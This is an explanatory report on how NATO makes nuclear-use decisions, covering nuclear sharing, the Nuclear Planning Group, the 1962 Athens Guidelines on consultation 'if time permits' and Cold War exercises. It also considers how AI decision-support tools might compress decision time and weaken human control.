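# AI-enabled military systems, decision time and human control in NATO's nuclear decisions

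## How NATO decides on nuclear weapons, and where AI enters

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of European and North American states whose defence has rested partly on nuclear weapons since its first strategy of 1949. Its members make nuclear policy by consensus, so a decision stands only if no member objects. The United States, the United Kingdom and France each have their own arsenal and keep the power to order its use. Nuclear consultation links the common policy to these national arsenals by having allies exchange views before a nuclear power decides whether to use nuclear weapons. This exchange takes time, and it does not give allies a vote or a veto over the decision.

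Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect how much time NATO governments have to make nuclear decisions. Armed forces use it to process sensor data, sort intelligence and draft plans. This may give governments longer to deliberate, or it may lead everyone to expect faster answers. An adversary's automated weapons may shorten the time further. How much these effects matter depends on who decides what, which has never been simple in NATO. Chatham House's *NATO nuclear policy* (2021) notes that the alliance's founding treaty mentions neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear deterrence.

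### Whose bombs, whose aircraft

Under nuclear sharing, the United States bases nuclear bombs in allied countries, and allied aircraft could deliver some of them once Washington authorized it. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* that there are 100 to 120 of these bombs, all B61-12s, mainly at six air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), from the same series in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gives about 100. The higher figure allows for bombs that may have gone to Lakenheath, a US air base in England where the nuclear facilities were still unfinished in late 2025. These are outside estimates, since much of the official data is secret.

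The aircraft are "dual-capable", meaning they can carry conventional or nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023) counted seven members that contribute them, though Greek and Turkish aircraft now have only a contingency role. The American F-35A is replacing older types. In June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy twelve F-35As and join the arrangement. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) expect the British aircraft to take on the nuclear role from the early 2030s.

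NATO calls US control and custody of the bombs "absolute". That is accurate when it comes to making them usable, because the bombs carry locks against unauthorized use and no ally can fly one anywhere until the United States releases it. It is harder to say whether an ally could stop a use that the US president had already authorized. *A Nuclear Veto?* (Majnemer, 2025) examines the means an ally would have. A host whose own pilots fly the mission can order them to stay on the ground. That would work for the 10 to 15 bombs at Ghedi in Italy. It would not work at Aviano, also in Italy, where American crews would deliver the 20 to 30 bombs, or at Incirlik in Türkiye, where American aircraft would first have to fly in to collect them. The United States could also decline to hand bombs to a host and send its own aircraft for them. The host might then close its airspace or obstruct the aircraft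 on the ground, but Majnemer leaves open whether any host would dare. Allies without bombs on their soil have less to withhold. Some have agreed to support a nuclear mission with refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences, but US forces can do those jobs too.

Several hosts asked for more than this during the Cold War, and lack of time was already an obstacle. Italy's 1962 agreement required the consent of both governments before any use. Canada's 1963 agreement also required both governments to authorize use, but it promised prior consultation only "where practical", and a 1965 exchange of notes set out emergencies in which the commander of North American air defence could go ahead without Canadian approval. The Canadian military had opposed joint authorization from the start, because the warheads in Canada were for shooting down Soviet bombers that would already be overhead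 by the time the warheads were needed.

### The Nuclear Planning Group

Allies work out their common nuclear policy in the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), usually at the level of defence ministers and with NATO's Secretary General in the chair. The NPG's remit covers doctrine, planning, force posture, exercises and the safety of the weapons, according to NATO's May 2026 page *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*. The North Atlantic Council (NAC), the alliance's principal political decision-making body, leaves nuclear matters to the NPG. Both bodies decide by consensus.

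In 1966, a committee of defence ministers under Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, recommended a standing process of nuclear consultation, and the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) first met in Washington the following April. Only seven allies sat in it at a time. The United States, the United Kingdom, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and the others rotated through the remaining three, a year at a time, until 1979.

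Officials below the ministers do most of the work. The NPG Staff Group, made up of members of the national delegations to NATO, prepares the meetings, gives political advice and makes sure ministers' instructions are carried out. The High Level Group, made up of policy directors from the capitals and chaired by the US, advises on planning, force posture and weapons safety. It dates from 1977, when the allies were worried about new Soviet missiles, especially the SS-20. It met in Helsinki on 21 October 2026 (NATO, 2026), with modernization and nuclear planning on the agenda, according to The Brussels Times. Little of what the ministers or these groups discuss becomes public. The ministers' statement of June 2026 was their first on the nuclear mission since 2007, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*.

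Every ally except France belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG). The NPG at first admitted only countries in NATO's integrated military command, which France left in 1966. NATO now says France stays out by choice. That choice fits France's long insistence on independence. Kristensen and Korda note that until July 2025, France had never publicly committed to coordinating its deterrent with anyone. NATO argues that separate French and British decisions are an advantage because an adversary has to reckon with Paris and London as well as with Washington and the alliance.

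The Northwood Declaration of July 2025 set up a UK–France Nuclear Steering Group. The British Cabinet Office and the French presidency lead the group jointly, and it first met that December. Its two member governments both have nuclear weapons, whereas NATO's Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) needs the agreement of every ally except France, and most of those allies have no nuclear weapons.

### Policy, response and use

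Accounts of NATO often run together three decisions that the allies would take in different places and under very different pressure of time.

The Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) sets NATO's peacetime nuclear policy, including what forces to keep, how to plan for their use and what to exercise. These decisions do not have to be made quickly. The current policy dates from 2024 and builds on a strategy document from 2022.

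The NAC decides the collective response to an armed attack. Article 5 of the treaty commits each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary", so each government chooses its own contribution even after all have agreed that the alliance should respond. In *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of NATO's Cold War debates on nuclear use, Michaels (2022) reads the article as neither restricting the type of weapon a member may use nor requiring it to consult the others first. Allies consulted because they thought it was in their interest.

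The power that owns a nuclear weapon decides whether to use it, after consulting its allies if there is time. This condition on consultation dates from NATO's Athens Guidelines of 1962. The United States made clear to its allies that in some cases, such as a large surprise attack on its own territory, it would not consider consulting them. Michaels writes that the allies accepted this.

A 2022 NATO factsheet, which Majnemer quotes, sounds stricter. It requires explicit approval by the NPG and authorization from the US President and the British Prime Minister for a nuclear mission. It also gives the NPG a role in wartime, whereas its Cold War remit covered only peacetime policy. Taken literally, the factsheet would let any NPG member block a NATO mission. But Majnemer finds few practical ways for an ally without bombs on its soil to stop the United States from using its own weapons outside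 NATO's procedure. In that case, consensus would determine whether the operation had the alliance's name and support, which is politically important, but a lack of consensus may not prevent the operation.

Allies have had reasons to leave unclear whose approval a nuclear strike needs. Majnemer describes a trade-off between credibility and consensus: an adversary has less to fear if every ally must approve, but if only Washington must, aircraft could take off with nuclear bombs against the host country's wishes. In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr suggested a clearer rule for a proposed NATO missile force, under which five members would decide by majority in wartime. Three non-nuclear allies could then have outvoted the United States and Britain on whether to fire nuclear weapons, and Michaels calls the scheme "scarcely credible".

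### From sensor to order

A nuclear decision in NATO would come at the end of a chain. In outline, for a war in Europe, it has six steps:

1. Detection: satellites, radars or other sensors register an attack or preparations for one.
2. Assessment: officers and intelligence analysts judge whether the signal is real and what it means.
3. Request: a commander asks for nuclear weapons. In Europe this would normally be the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), probably acting on requests from commanders nearer the front.
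4. Consultation: allied governments exchange views, through NATO or directly with the nuclear power.
5. Decision: the leader of the nuclear power refuses or grants release, the authorization that makes the weapons available to the commander for use.
6. Execution: the order travels down to the crews, who check it and carry it out.

Warning time is the interval between the detection of an attack, or of preparations for one, and its effect. Decision time is the part of that interval left for judgement and deliberation after detection, communication and execution. Even good sensors use some of the available time. According to a US Defense Department assessment cited by Kristensen and Korda, China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch, and the alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. A leader who wanted to fire before the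 incoming missiles landed would have only minutes in total. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders might have days or weeks in other circumstances. A request from SACEUR in the second week of a conventional war would give allies far more time to consult than a warning of missiles heading for North America, so a claim about AI and nuclear decisions needs to specify which situation it concerns.

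The people, procedures, sensors and networks that serve the chain are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that a much larger number of ordinary military networks feed into them or could. In NATO the third C can also stand for "consultation", which suits an alliance whose network has to carry a discussion among governments as well as an order. Kristensen and colleagues use that version of the term when they report that the alliance added an initial $500 million in November 2024 to modernize these systems.

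Detection was the first stage to be automated. Computers have filtered radar and satellite signals since the Cold War, with people on duty to judge the alarms. Newer software is being introduced at later stages, in assessment and in the planning and drafting that surround a request. Much of it is decision-support software, which gathers, summarizes or ranks information and options for a person who keeps the formal authority to decide. Shanahan mentions the computer vision models of Project Maven, a US military programme that began in 2017, and language models that staff officers might use to frame a problem or analyse a mission. Neither is formally a nuclear system, but both could shape the understanding of events on which a nuclear recommendation is based. NATO's own commands and political staffs have also begun to adopt AI software.

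It is uncertain how far AI has entered NC3 itself. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now helps develop and operate many NC3 systems. They assume it is used mainly for support work, such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring of forces, and not for targeting, launch authority or advising leaders in a crisis. Shanahan, writing some months earlier, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. The two accounts are compatible if "directly" excludes maintenance and training. Both rely on what secretive governments let outsiders see, so the absence of evidence is only weak reassurance.

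No nuclear-armed state says publicly that it has delegated the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine, and several have pledged to keep that decision under human control.

### Formal authority and human control

A government can keep such a pledge to the letter and still lose much of human control in the fuller sense. That sense includes a person's authority over a decision and the time, information and freedom needed to exercise it. A president might have four minutes to decide, one recommended option on a screen and no way to find out how the software arrived at it. The president would still have full formal authority and could refuse, but would have no good grounds for refusing or agreeing.

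Shanahan worries more about AI influencing leaders without their knowledge than about machines with launch authority, a danger he thinks governments understand and can rule out fairly easily. An error in one model could spread through connected systems. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make the error harder to catch, and he expects this bias to be worst under stress and short deadlines. In those conditions, there may be no time to ask what part AI played in the intelligence. He grants that AI could also improve early warning and so help stabilize a crisis, but he expects the dangers to outweigh the gains if nuclear decisions become much faster or involve people less. These are a practitioner's inferences, not findings from a real crisis or an experiment.

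Consultation can similarly become a formality in which allies take part but have no influence. Michaels notes that Cold War "consultation" sometimes meant informing allies of a decision already taken, and that it was conspicuously absent in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

AI's effect on consultation is so far a matter of inference. Faster analysis could give allied governments more time to talk. They could also all receive the same AI-generated summary before any had checked it against its own intelligence, and might then agree quickly and for poor reasons. The allies would gain the time saved only if no one else used it first. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. A faster decision in Washington does not by itself give other allied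 governments more time to discuss it.

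## The Athens Guidelines: consultation if time permits

In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, announced that the United States would depend mainly on its capacity to "retaliate instantly", by means and at places "of our own choosing". Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, wondered whether "our" included the allies. "Instantly" seemed to leave no time to consult them. That March he proposed the slogan "No annihilation without consultation", which Klaus Knorr later adapted into the phrase Michaels used as the title of his archival study, *No Annihilation Without Representation*. Pearson also wanted collective decisions that would not slow the allies down in an emergency, and NATO spent the next three decades looking for a way to combine consultation with speed.

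Dulles took up the question when the NAC met in Paris on 23 April 1954. In the plenary session, the Council accepted a Canadian resolution on consultation. Speaking of consultation in general, the American side warned that there would be "no capacity for action if we spend all our time talking", according to a telegram from Hughes (1954), the US representative on the Council. In a closed session, Dulles applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. He told the ministers that Washington would consult, but that in some contingencies it could not do so "without itself endangering the very security we seek to protect". He suggested that the allies should, as far as feasible, agree in advance on what they would do.

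Dulles had in mind a nearly automatic arrangement in which nuclear use would follow once NATO put its defence plans into effect. He told the same session that the allies must now treat nuclear weapons as "conventional", and Michaels infers that he saw no special need to consult about them. Senior officers drafting MC 48, the alliance's strategic guidance of November 1954, at first wanted a general alert to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, but the final text omitted every reference to that authority. According to a memorandum from the White House (1954) that December, President Eisenhower also insisted that if US forces were to stay in Europe, the United States must be free to act outside any NATO plan and use atomic weapons on its own decision when those forces were under threat.

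### Three kinds of attack

By the late 1950s this no longer satisfied the allies. NATO agreed in December 1957 that the United States would keep warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in wartime, so several governments would have to decide whether their own troops should fire them. Planners had also begun to expect smaller wars, such as a seizure of West Berlin, in which a nuclear strike would be a deliberate choice.

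Nobody could say with confidence who would decide whether NATO used nuclear weapons. Some believed that American commanders already had authority to use them if attacked. General Adolf Heusinger, West Germany's most senior officer, believed that SACEUR needed the unanimous approval of the NAC. In May 1961 the United States asked the allies for ideas. Dirk Stikker, NATO's Secretary General, suggested weighted voting or letting a small group of states decide for the rest, but the United States accepted neither.

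The Athens Guidelines, which NATO ministers approved in May 1962, tied consultation to the kind of attack. Michaels gives their three categories:

- Nuclear attack: if the Soviet Union attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, the possibilities for consultation would be "extremely limited".
- Large conventional attack: the allies "anticipated" that consultation would take place.
- Lesser aggression: if a more ambiguous attack threatened NATO forces and territory, and conventional forces could not hold it, a decision to use nuclear weapons would be "subject to prior consultation" in the NAC.

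The Athens Guidelines promise consultation more firmly when the attack is smaller. Eisenhower had once made a similar distinction about the use of British bases. He thought that if war broke out "in, so to speak, normal fashion", the United States could not wholly disregard British views, but that after a "Pearl Harbor type of attack" it would have to act at once. In 1962, the United States and Britain also promised to consult the alliance about nuclear use anywhere in the world "if time permits", according to the National Security Archive (2005), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

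The guidelines contained no procedure, so they did not settle who would judge what kind of attack NATO faced or whether time permitted consultation. A US Defense Department analysis of July 1962 called the decision process "obscure". General Maxwell Taylor, soon to become chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Kennedy that the president would release the weapons and that the NAC or allied governments would then direct their use. He added that nobody had officially defined how the NAC would reach such a decision.

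General Lauris Norstad, then SACEUR, also thought the matter would pass to the NAC after release. But the NAC ambassadors would have to ask their capitals for instructions, and nobody had settled whether a majority would be enough. Norstad later hinted that he would have gone to the countries concerned one by one. His successor, Lyman Lemnitzer, was asked during a 1966 exercise what he did with requests for selective nuclear release, and he answered that he put them on the Secretary General's desk.

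Part of the difficulty was that consultation relied on diplomatic channels, which Time's *NATO Tidying the War Room* describes as dangerously slow. McNamara wanted a committee of defence ministers to improve consultation, in effect by replacing these channels with a "hotline" network. Faster communication would have brought the allies' views to Washington sooner, but it could not settle what Washington had to do with them.

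### Special weight for the most affected

In 1967 NATO adopted the strategy of flexible response, which made this question more important in practice. The allies would first try to stop an attack with conventional forces. If that failed, they would escalate deliberately, beginning with a limited number of nuclear strikes. Someone would have to decide when conventional defence had failed, and the allies wanted to be consulted at that point.

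That April, West Germany, the likely battlefield, demanded that host countries have a "special influence" on the decision. A year later the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected: the country on or from whose territory the weapons would be used, the country supplying the warheads, and the country supplying or manning the aircraft or missiles.

If a Belgian aircraft took off from Belgium and dropped an American bomb on Soviet troops in West Germany, the views of Belgium, the United States and West Germany would all carry special weight. Denmark could give its view, but it would carry no special weight, even if Denmark feared retaliation. The rule did not specify how much extra weight those three views had or what should happen if West Germany objected and Belgium agreed. Majnemer therefore finds its implications unclear. It gave a host a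 stronger voice but no formal veto. Norway had already met this reluctance to grant a veto in 1960, when it asked that no allied atomic weapon strike a target on its territory without its approval. Norstad replied that commanders would obtain prior approval "to the maximum practicable extent".

West Germany had mixed interests. Its officials expected that a late decision would bring the war, and widespread nuclear destruction, deep into the country. They therefore preferred a quick decision, and knew that long talks among all the allies would prevent one. They also thought that too many fingers on the "safety catch" would weaken deterrence. Bonn therefore sought bilateral arrangements with the nuclear powers. It reached an understanding with Washington in 1968. From 1971 it also had an agreement that the British prime minister would consult the chancellor directly before releasing British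 nuclear weapons stored in Germany, even if circumstances ruled out consultation in NATO.

### The quarrel over a fixed procedure

In the summer of 1968 Manlio Brosio, who had succeeded Stikker as Secretary General, had NATO's staff send the allies a questionnaire. Who would take the final decision? Could a member government start consultation, or only a commander such as SACEUR? Should the allies try to reach a common judgement on the timing, place, type and number of weapons? Who would take their views to the nuclear power, and would that power report back?

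The United States deliberately did not reply. By December the other allies in the NPG had agreed on several principles. Requests would go to the NAC or to the Defence Planning Committee, which handled defence matters without France. Governments would give their views there, and the Secretary General would pass them to the nuclear powers. The nuclear power would still decide, and the allies did not aim for unanimity. Canadian and British representatives suggested going further and letting the NAC or the committee veto nuclear use even after the US president had released the weapons.

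Washington opposed the veto and did not want detailed procedures either. Melvin Laird, the US defense secretary, explained why to Brosio in February 1969, and a National Security Council staff paper filled out the reasoning that April. Set beside the strategy of flexible response, the American argument went as follows:

1. NATO would turn to nuclear weapons when its conventional defence was failing, so delay could be disastrous.
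2. A detailed procedure would put organizations and preconditions between the commander's request and the president's decision.
3. Any of these could fail. Communications might break down or the NAC might be unable to meet, and an enemy could cause this by attacking them.
4. Soviet leaders who noticed the weakness would doubt that NATO could respond, and might be tempted to test it.

A procedure meant to restrain nuclear use could therefore paralyse the decision and make an attack more likely.

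Brosio told Laird that there had to be "a plausible way fixed ahead of time" for all the allies, "especially the smallest", to be heard in a crisis. He did not set out his case in steps, but his remarks and the allies' proposals support this reconstruction:

1. A nuclear war in Europe could reach any ally, including one whose views carried no special weight.
2. The words "if time permits" leave the nuclear power to judge whether there is time.
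3. Larger allies can reach Washington through private arrangements, which most small allies lack.
4. Without a common route, a small ally might learn of a request only after Washington had made up its mind.

Declassified records support much of this. The National Security Archive traces Britain's private arrangements back to December 1950, when President Truman promised Prime Minister Attlee that he would consult London before any use of the bomb, except after an attack on the United States, but refused to put the promise in writing. A 1952 communiqué made the use of American bases in Britain a matter for "joint decision", though "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". The 1958 Murphy–Dean agreement set out how the president and the prime minister would decide together if they could hold a call. If warning was short, bombers could take off and fly to a set line, which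 they would not cross without further orders. This protected the aircraft and gave the leaders a little more time to decide. Washington kept such understandings secret, partly so that other allies would not ask for the same.

Allies also had reason to fear hearing too late. US officials discussed letting SACEUR approach Washington informally without telling other allies that he was considering nuclear use. In their view, even a formal request would create no duty to consult NATO until the United States had tentatively decided to grant it.

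The American argument is strong against a veto. If the NAC had to approve every strike, an enemy could block NATO's response by putting the NAC out of action. The argument is weaker against the principles of December 1968, which left the decision with the nuclear power. A procedure could give allies a fixed period to give their views, after which the president would be free to act. An attack on the NAC would then prevent consultation but not the response. Officials could still fear that a president would hesitate to cut short a process the allies had agreed on, but this is a smaller danger than NATO being unable to respond.

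Consultation had another drawback, because an adversary could watch for it. In early 1983 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told some of its station chiefs to look for NATO's nuclear consultations as a sign of a coming attack. New American missiles were about to shorten Soviet warning time, and Moscow wanted to regain some of it. Michaels thinks the Soviets were badly mistaken to believe that NATO would start the war, but the KGB's description of the consultation procedure was mostly accurate. Consultation that lasted long enough to be useful might also have given Soviet leaders time to strike first.

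Not every small ally wanted a larger part in the decision. In the mid-1950s some in the Danish government worried that a share in it would bring heavy responsibility. They also worried that if Danes knew their government could influence nuclear use, they would press it to refuse.

### Not mandatory

The United States largely got its way. In May 1974 Donald Rumsfeld, speaking for the United States at a NATO meeting, reminded the allies that consultation did not have "as an objective the development of a collective view". The previous year the United States had signed an agreement with the Soviet Union that required both countries to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if nuclear war threatened. Some allies thought this gave talks with Moscow priority over talks with them. American officials replied that the Athens Guidelines still applied and that the agreement would not bind anyone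 once war had begun.

By the 1980s officials described roughly the same sequence but differed on the details. General Bernard Rogers, then SACEUR, told the US Senate in 1982 that he would send an early notification, then a warning and finally a request, which would go at the same time to NATO headquarters, all the defence ministers and the two nuclear powers. In a British government document of 1983, requests would go to every government and to the NAC, whose views would reach the nuclear powers "if time permitted". The British prime minister would meanwhile consult the US president and the German chancellor.

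A 1985 report to the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee reached the legal conclusion that consultation on nuclear use "is not mandatory", because the Athens Guidelines promise it "time and circumstances permitting". The chain of command did not require consultation before release either. On this reading, a president who decided that there was no time would be using an exception built into the promise. The report was not a NATO decision, and NATO's 2022 factsheet on nuclear sharing is worded much more strictly. But the report's conclusion agrees with what American officials had been telling the allies since 1954.

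Michaels concludes that NATO's leaders chose vagueness because it kept the alliance together in peacetime, at the risk of chaos if they ever had to authorize nuclear use, but their judgement was never tested in war.

### Where faster systems would cut into consultation

The guidelines predate military AI by decades, so applying them to it requires inference. NATO has also replaced the strategies that accompanied them. But how long governments could consult still depends on whether they face a missile attack or a faltering conventional defence.

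After a nuclear attack, three minutes gained or lost through software could matter greatly to a president who had only minutes to decide. The difference would change little for the other allies, who could expect almost no time for consultation either way.

Faster systems matter more to consultation in a large conventional attack or a lesser aggression, where missile flight time does not set the deadline. The time available then depends on how long the defence holds, how soon a commander sends a request, how quickly messages travel and how long capitals take to instruct their ambassadors. AI could affect all of these. Autonomous drones might wear down a defence sooner than planners expected, and a headquarters that uses software to draft its request could send it earlier. AI could also detect an adversary's preparations sooner, which might give allied governments extra days to talk before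 any request arrived.

The time considered acceptable for consultation could also shrink. If a commander's staff can produce options in an hour, a day of discussion among more than thirty governments may look like an unacceptable delay, even when the front would hold for a week. The nuclear power could then wrongly conclude that time did not permit consultation.

The first assessment of an attack might matter even more, since how much consultation allies can expect depends on the kind of attack. Software might combine reports of missile movements, jammed satellites and drone strikes, and rate a nuclear attack as imminent. Leaders who accepted that rating would think they had little time to consult, yet the events so far might amount only to a lesser aggression, for which the Athens Guidelines promised prior consultation. Human analysts can make the same mistake, but an automated rating could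 spread it faster. Allies who saw the rating only after Washington had acted on it would be too late to dispute it.

### Agreeing in advance

Allies can also do some of their deliberating before a crisis, as Dulles suggested in 1954. Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, argued for this in the NPG in 1969. *The Case for Nuclear Consultation with NATO* (Lutsch, 2016) quotes his view that front-line countries without nuclear weapons would leave the decision to others, provided they had first had the chance in peacetime to think the problem through and agree in principle on what an emergency might require. That November NATO adopted provisional political guidelines for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons. Lutsch considers the compromise central to European confidence in American protection, particularly in West Germany, and urges NATO to resume confidential, high-level talks of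 this kind.

Kamp (2025) makes a more detailed proposal in *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy for NATO*. He argues that the alliance has no agreed nuclear strategy, because its public statements do not explain what nuclear use would be for, when NATO would consider it or how the allies would consult. He does not discuss the nuclear policy that NATO adopted in 2024, which may cover some of these points. His nine recommendations include aiming the strategy mainly at Russia, keeping the option of first use and explaining the policy to the public. In his view, nuclear use should have a political purpose, to persuade an attacker to stop, but it should cause real damage because a symbolic explosion over empty land could look like a lack of resolve.

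Kamp would essentially keep the Cold War rules for consultation. Countries that host American bombs, provide aircraft or support the mission in other ways would have the most say, and France would join the talks. The nuclear powers would still decide, with no majority votes or vetoes. He expects enough time to consult, because Russia can no longer send large forces rapidly across Europe as the Soviet Union might have done.

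It is unclear how complete the old rules were. Kamp writes that NATO set consultation procedures when it concluded its General Political Guidelines in 1986. Michaels finds that the procedures were deliberately vague up to the mid-1980s, but this account ends there because most of the later documents remain closed. The allies may have settled in 1986 what they had avoided settling since 1962, but the available documents do not yet show how firmly.

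Kamp's confidence about time is also hard to reconcile with his view that NATO would probably consider nuclear weapons only if Russia had used them against the alliance or was about to. Those circumstances are the closest to the nuclear attack for which the Athens Guidelines expected "extremely limited" consultation. A single Russian strike on a port might still leave days for discussion, but signs of an imminent launch might not. Kamp points out that drone swarms cannot occupy territory. They could still shorten the time for consultation by damaging air bases and communications.

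If Russia made the limited advance into Estonia or Latvia that Kamp considers possible, his list of the most affected countries could also give the country under attack less say than Belgium or Italy. Majnemer notes that today's nuclear hosts all lie away from NATO's front line, while Poland and the Baltic states are more exposed. The 1968 rule gave weight to the views of a country where the weapons would explode, but Kamp thinks NATO strikes on allied territory are now hardly imaginable.

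Majnemer's broader objection is based on the trade-off she sees between credibility and consensus. She expects both Washington and the more exposed allies to oppose any real allied veto. Kamp avoids this problem by ruling out vetoes, but his rules would then depend on trust that the United States would follow them, and she thinks the Trump administration has weakened that trust. An open debate could also expose disagreement. Majnemer cites a survey in which most German and Dutch respondents opposed nuclear use even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. Governments might leave the rules vague to avoid provoking their voters or Washington.

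Lutsch warns that consultation does not always restrain the United States, because allies have often pressed it to accept more nuclear risk than it wanted. Consultation is also slow. By Kamp's account, NATO took from 1969 to the mid-1980s to move from guidelines on first use to guidelines that also covered what to do if the enemy kept fighting. Military software changes much faster, and an advance agreement helps only if the crisis resembles the one the allies discussed.

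Kamp argues that governments should rehearse whatever they agree. In NATO's current nuclear exercise, Steadfast Noon, forces practise military tasks such as handling bombs and loading aircraft. The allies also practised the political procedures for nuclear use in WINTEX, a Cold War exercise that ended in the late 1980s.

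## Cold War exercises: how long a nuclear request took

WINTEX was one of several Cold War exercises in which NATO practised asking for nuclear weapons and deciding whether to use them. NATO never made such a request in a real war, so the records of these exercises are the closest evidence of how long one would have taken. They are fairly good evidence of the order in which messages would have travelled and where they would have been delayed, but much weaker evidence of how long governments would have deliberated, because military staff or junior officials usually played the governments.

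Most of the requests were for "selective release", meaning authorization for a limited number of nuclear strikes after a conventional defence had begun to fail. The timings therefore apply to the kind of war in which the Athens Guidelines led allies to expect consultation. They do not show what would happen in the few minutes after a surprise missile attack.

### SACEUR's three messages

In 1982 testimony that Michaels quotes in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, General Rogers, then SACEUR, said he planned to send an early notification and a warning before the release request itself. The request would go to all its recipients at once, which would be faster than passing it along a chain. The replies would be harder to speed up, because the ambassadors still had to wait for instructions from their capitals.

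The first two messages would save time by letting governments start discussing the request before it was ready. A defence minister could call colleagues, ask the national intelligence service about the state of the front and find out what parliament would tolerate. But ministers might be discussing a strike before the commander had settled its targets and size.

Rogers said the early notification was meant to "get the political authorities thinking in terms of giving this permission". His wording suggests he mainly wanted governments to get used to the idea of nuclear use before he asked for it. They could equally have used the extra time to look for alternatives, such as sending reserves or offering a ceasefire.

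### Whiskey before Romeo

The 1975 exercise WINTEX-75 shows that many people would have handled a request after it left the commander. SACEUR and his counterpart for the Atlantic, SACLANT, sent a handful of warnings and release requests to the Defence Planning Committee. The Military Committee, made up of the allies' senior military representatives, advised the Defence Planning Committee. National capitals also contributed. In London, a mock Cabinet read the messages and told the British ambassador to NATO what position to take. The Defence Planning Committee then discussed the request and gave its views to the Secretary General, who passed them to the nuclear powers.

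The Military Committee's place in this route had been in dispute since the late 1960s. The committee wanted an active part, but a larger role risked adding another layer between the commanders and the politicians. The allies agreed that its members could advise if they presented their own countries' positions and did not try to form a collective view. In 1974 the allies confirmed that the commanders were mainly responsible for military advice on nuclear use. This kept one stage of the route short, but it also made the commander requesting the weapons the main source of advice on whether they were needed.

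Communications were slow in WINTEX-75, as they had been in earlier exercises. US officials worried about how long warnings and requests took to travel from commanders to the Defence Planning Committee and the capitals. Commanders had to send a warning (a "Whiskey" message) before each request for selective release (a "Romeo" message), to make up for the delay and leave some time for deliberation.

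A Whiskey message gave governments an earlier start but did not make a Romeo message travel faster. The earlier start would help only if the commander could foresee the need. If a front held for days and then collapsed in an afternoon, the two messages might arrive almost together. A cautious commander could send the warning at the first sign of trouble, but governments that received such warnings repeatedly might begin to ignore them.

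The allies also had to decide what to tell the enemy. The guidelines that NATO adopted in 1969 treated first use mainly as a signal of resolve, so the other side had to understand that the strike was limited. In May 1974 the NPG began a study of how to communicate this. A message sent before NATO had decided on nuclear use would amount to an ultimatum. A message sent after the decision but before the explosion would only explain the coming strike, and the enemy might still use the time to strike first. The allies also debated whether to make the message public. A public warning could show that NATO was acting as a last resort, but it could also set off protests and make it harder for Soviet leaders to back down without losing face. A secret message through diplomats or a hotline would avoid some of these problems.

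Reviewers of the 1983 exercise, WINTEX-CIMEX 83, noted that NATO still had no formal procedure for these messages. Unless the same governments had agreed on the wording beforehand, in a war they would have had to settle it while discussing the strike.

### Requests written to be approved

Faster communications would not have fixed the fault that an analyst at RAND, an American research organization, found in a 1968 exercise called Fallex 68. Carne (1968), in *SACEUR's Selective Release Procedures and Nuclear Policy Decisions*, argued that NATO had adapted its nuclear procedure from the one that field commanders use to ask for artillery, air support or reinforcements. The request moved upwards like this:

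1. A local commander, usually at the head of a corps, concluded that conventional forces could no longer cope.
2. The army group above the corps, or an air force command at the same level, turned this into a formal NATO request. No lower level had the authority to make one.
3. Each higher headquarters in turn judged whether the case was adequate, which in practice meant whether the situation was hopeless, and whether it agreed with the request.
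4. The request reached national leaders, who alone could make the decision.

The method works for artillery because the chain is short and the officer who decides is close to the battle. A request to start using nuclear weapons would have been considered by several headquarters before it reached national leaders, who were far from the front. It would have described how to help one commander in one battle, but the leaders would have had to decide whether the whole alliance should cross the nuclear threshold. Carne suspected that the procedure was left over from a time when planners saw nuclear weapons as more powerful artillery. Some headquarters still assigned nuclear operations to the staff section for fire support.

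This system gave staff officers a reason to make their situation look bad. Michaels, citing the RAND paper, writes that effort at Fallex 68 went into getting officers to write requests that made the situation look desperate enough for senior leaders to approve them. Carne says more mildly that much effort had gone into training staffs to write "good" requests, and he mentions "nuclear-request gamesmanship" that he planned to describe in later papers. This is one analyst's judgement, in a short internal paper based on his observations and a survey after the exercise. The incentive is still easy to believe, because a commander who expects every level above him to ask whether his position is hopeless has little reason to dwell on what might still work.

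A slanted request can also delay the decision. Ministers who suspect exaggeration will want to check the request against reports from their own forces, which may take longer than reading it did. If they skip the check, they can answer sooner, but they will be relying on the commander's account.

Carne wanted NATO to stop using requests to reach nuclear decisions. Instead, local commanders would report what was happening and what they could do about it. The headquarters above them would add a wider view and more options, and the top commanders would compare the options without arguing for a nuclear one. NATO does not seem to have dropped the request, since Rogers still described one fourteen years later. Software that drafts and summarizes staff papers could speed up both requests and reports, but only reports with options would help a government that wanted to consider more than approving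 or refusing a request.

### The missing politicians

The people who would decide on a nuclear request rarely took part in exercises, so most exercises could not show how long governments would take to weigh one. After WINTEX-75, the West German ambassador to NATO complained that his country had sent senior people but others had not, and that this made the exercise less useful. An American assessment of WINTEX-77 found too much military play and too little political play. Players tended to skip the "complicated procedures and weighty decisions" involved in getting fifteen nations to go to war together.

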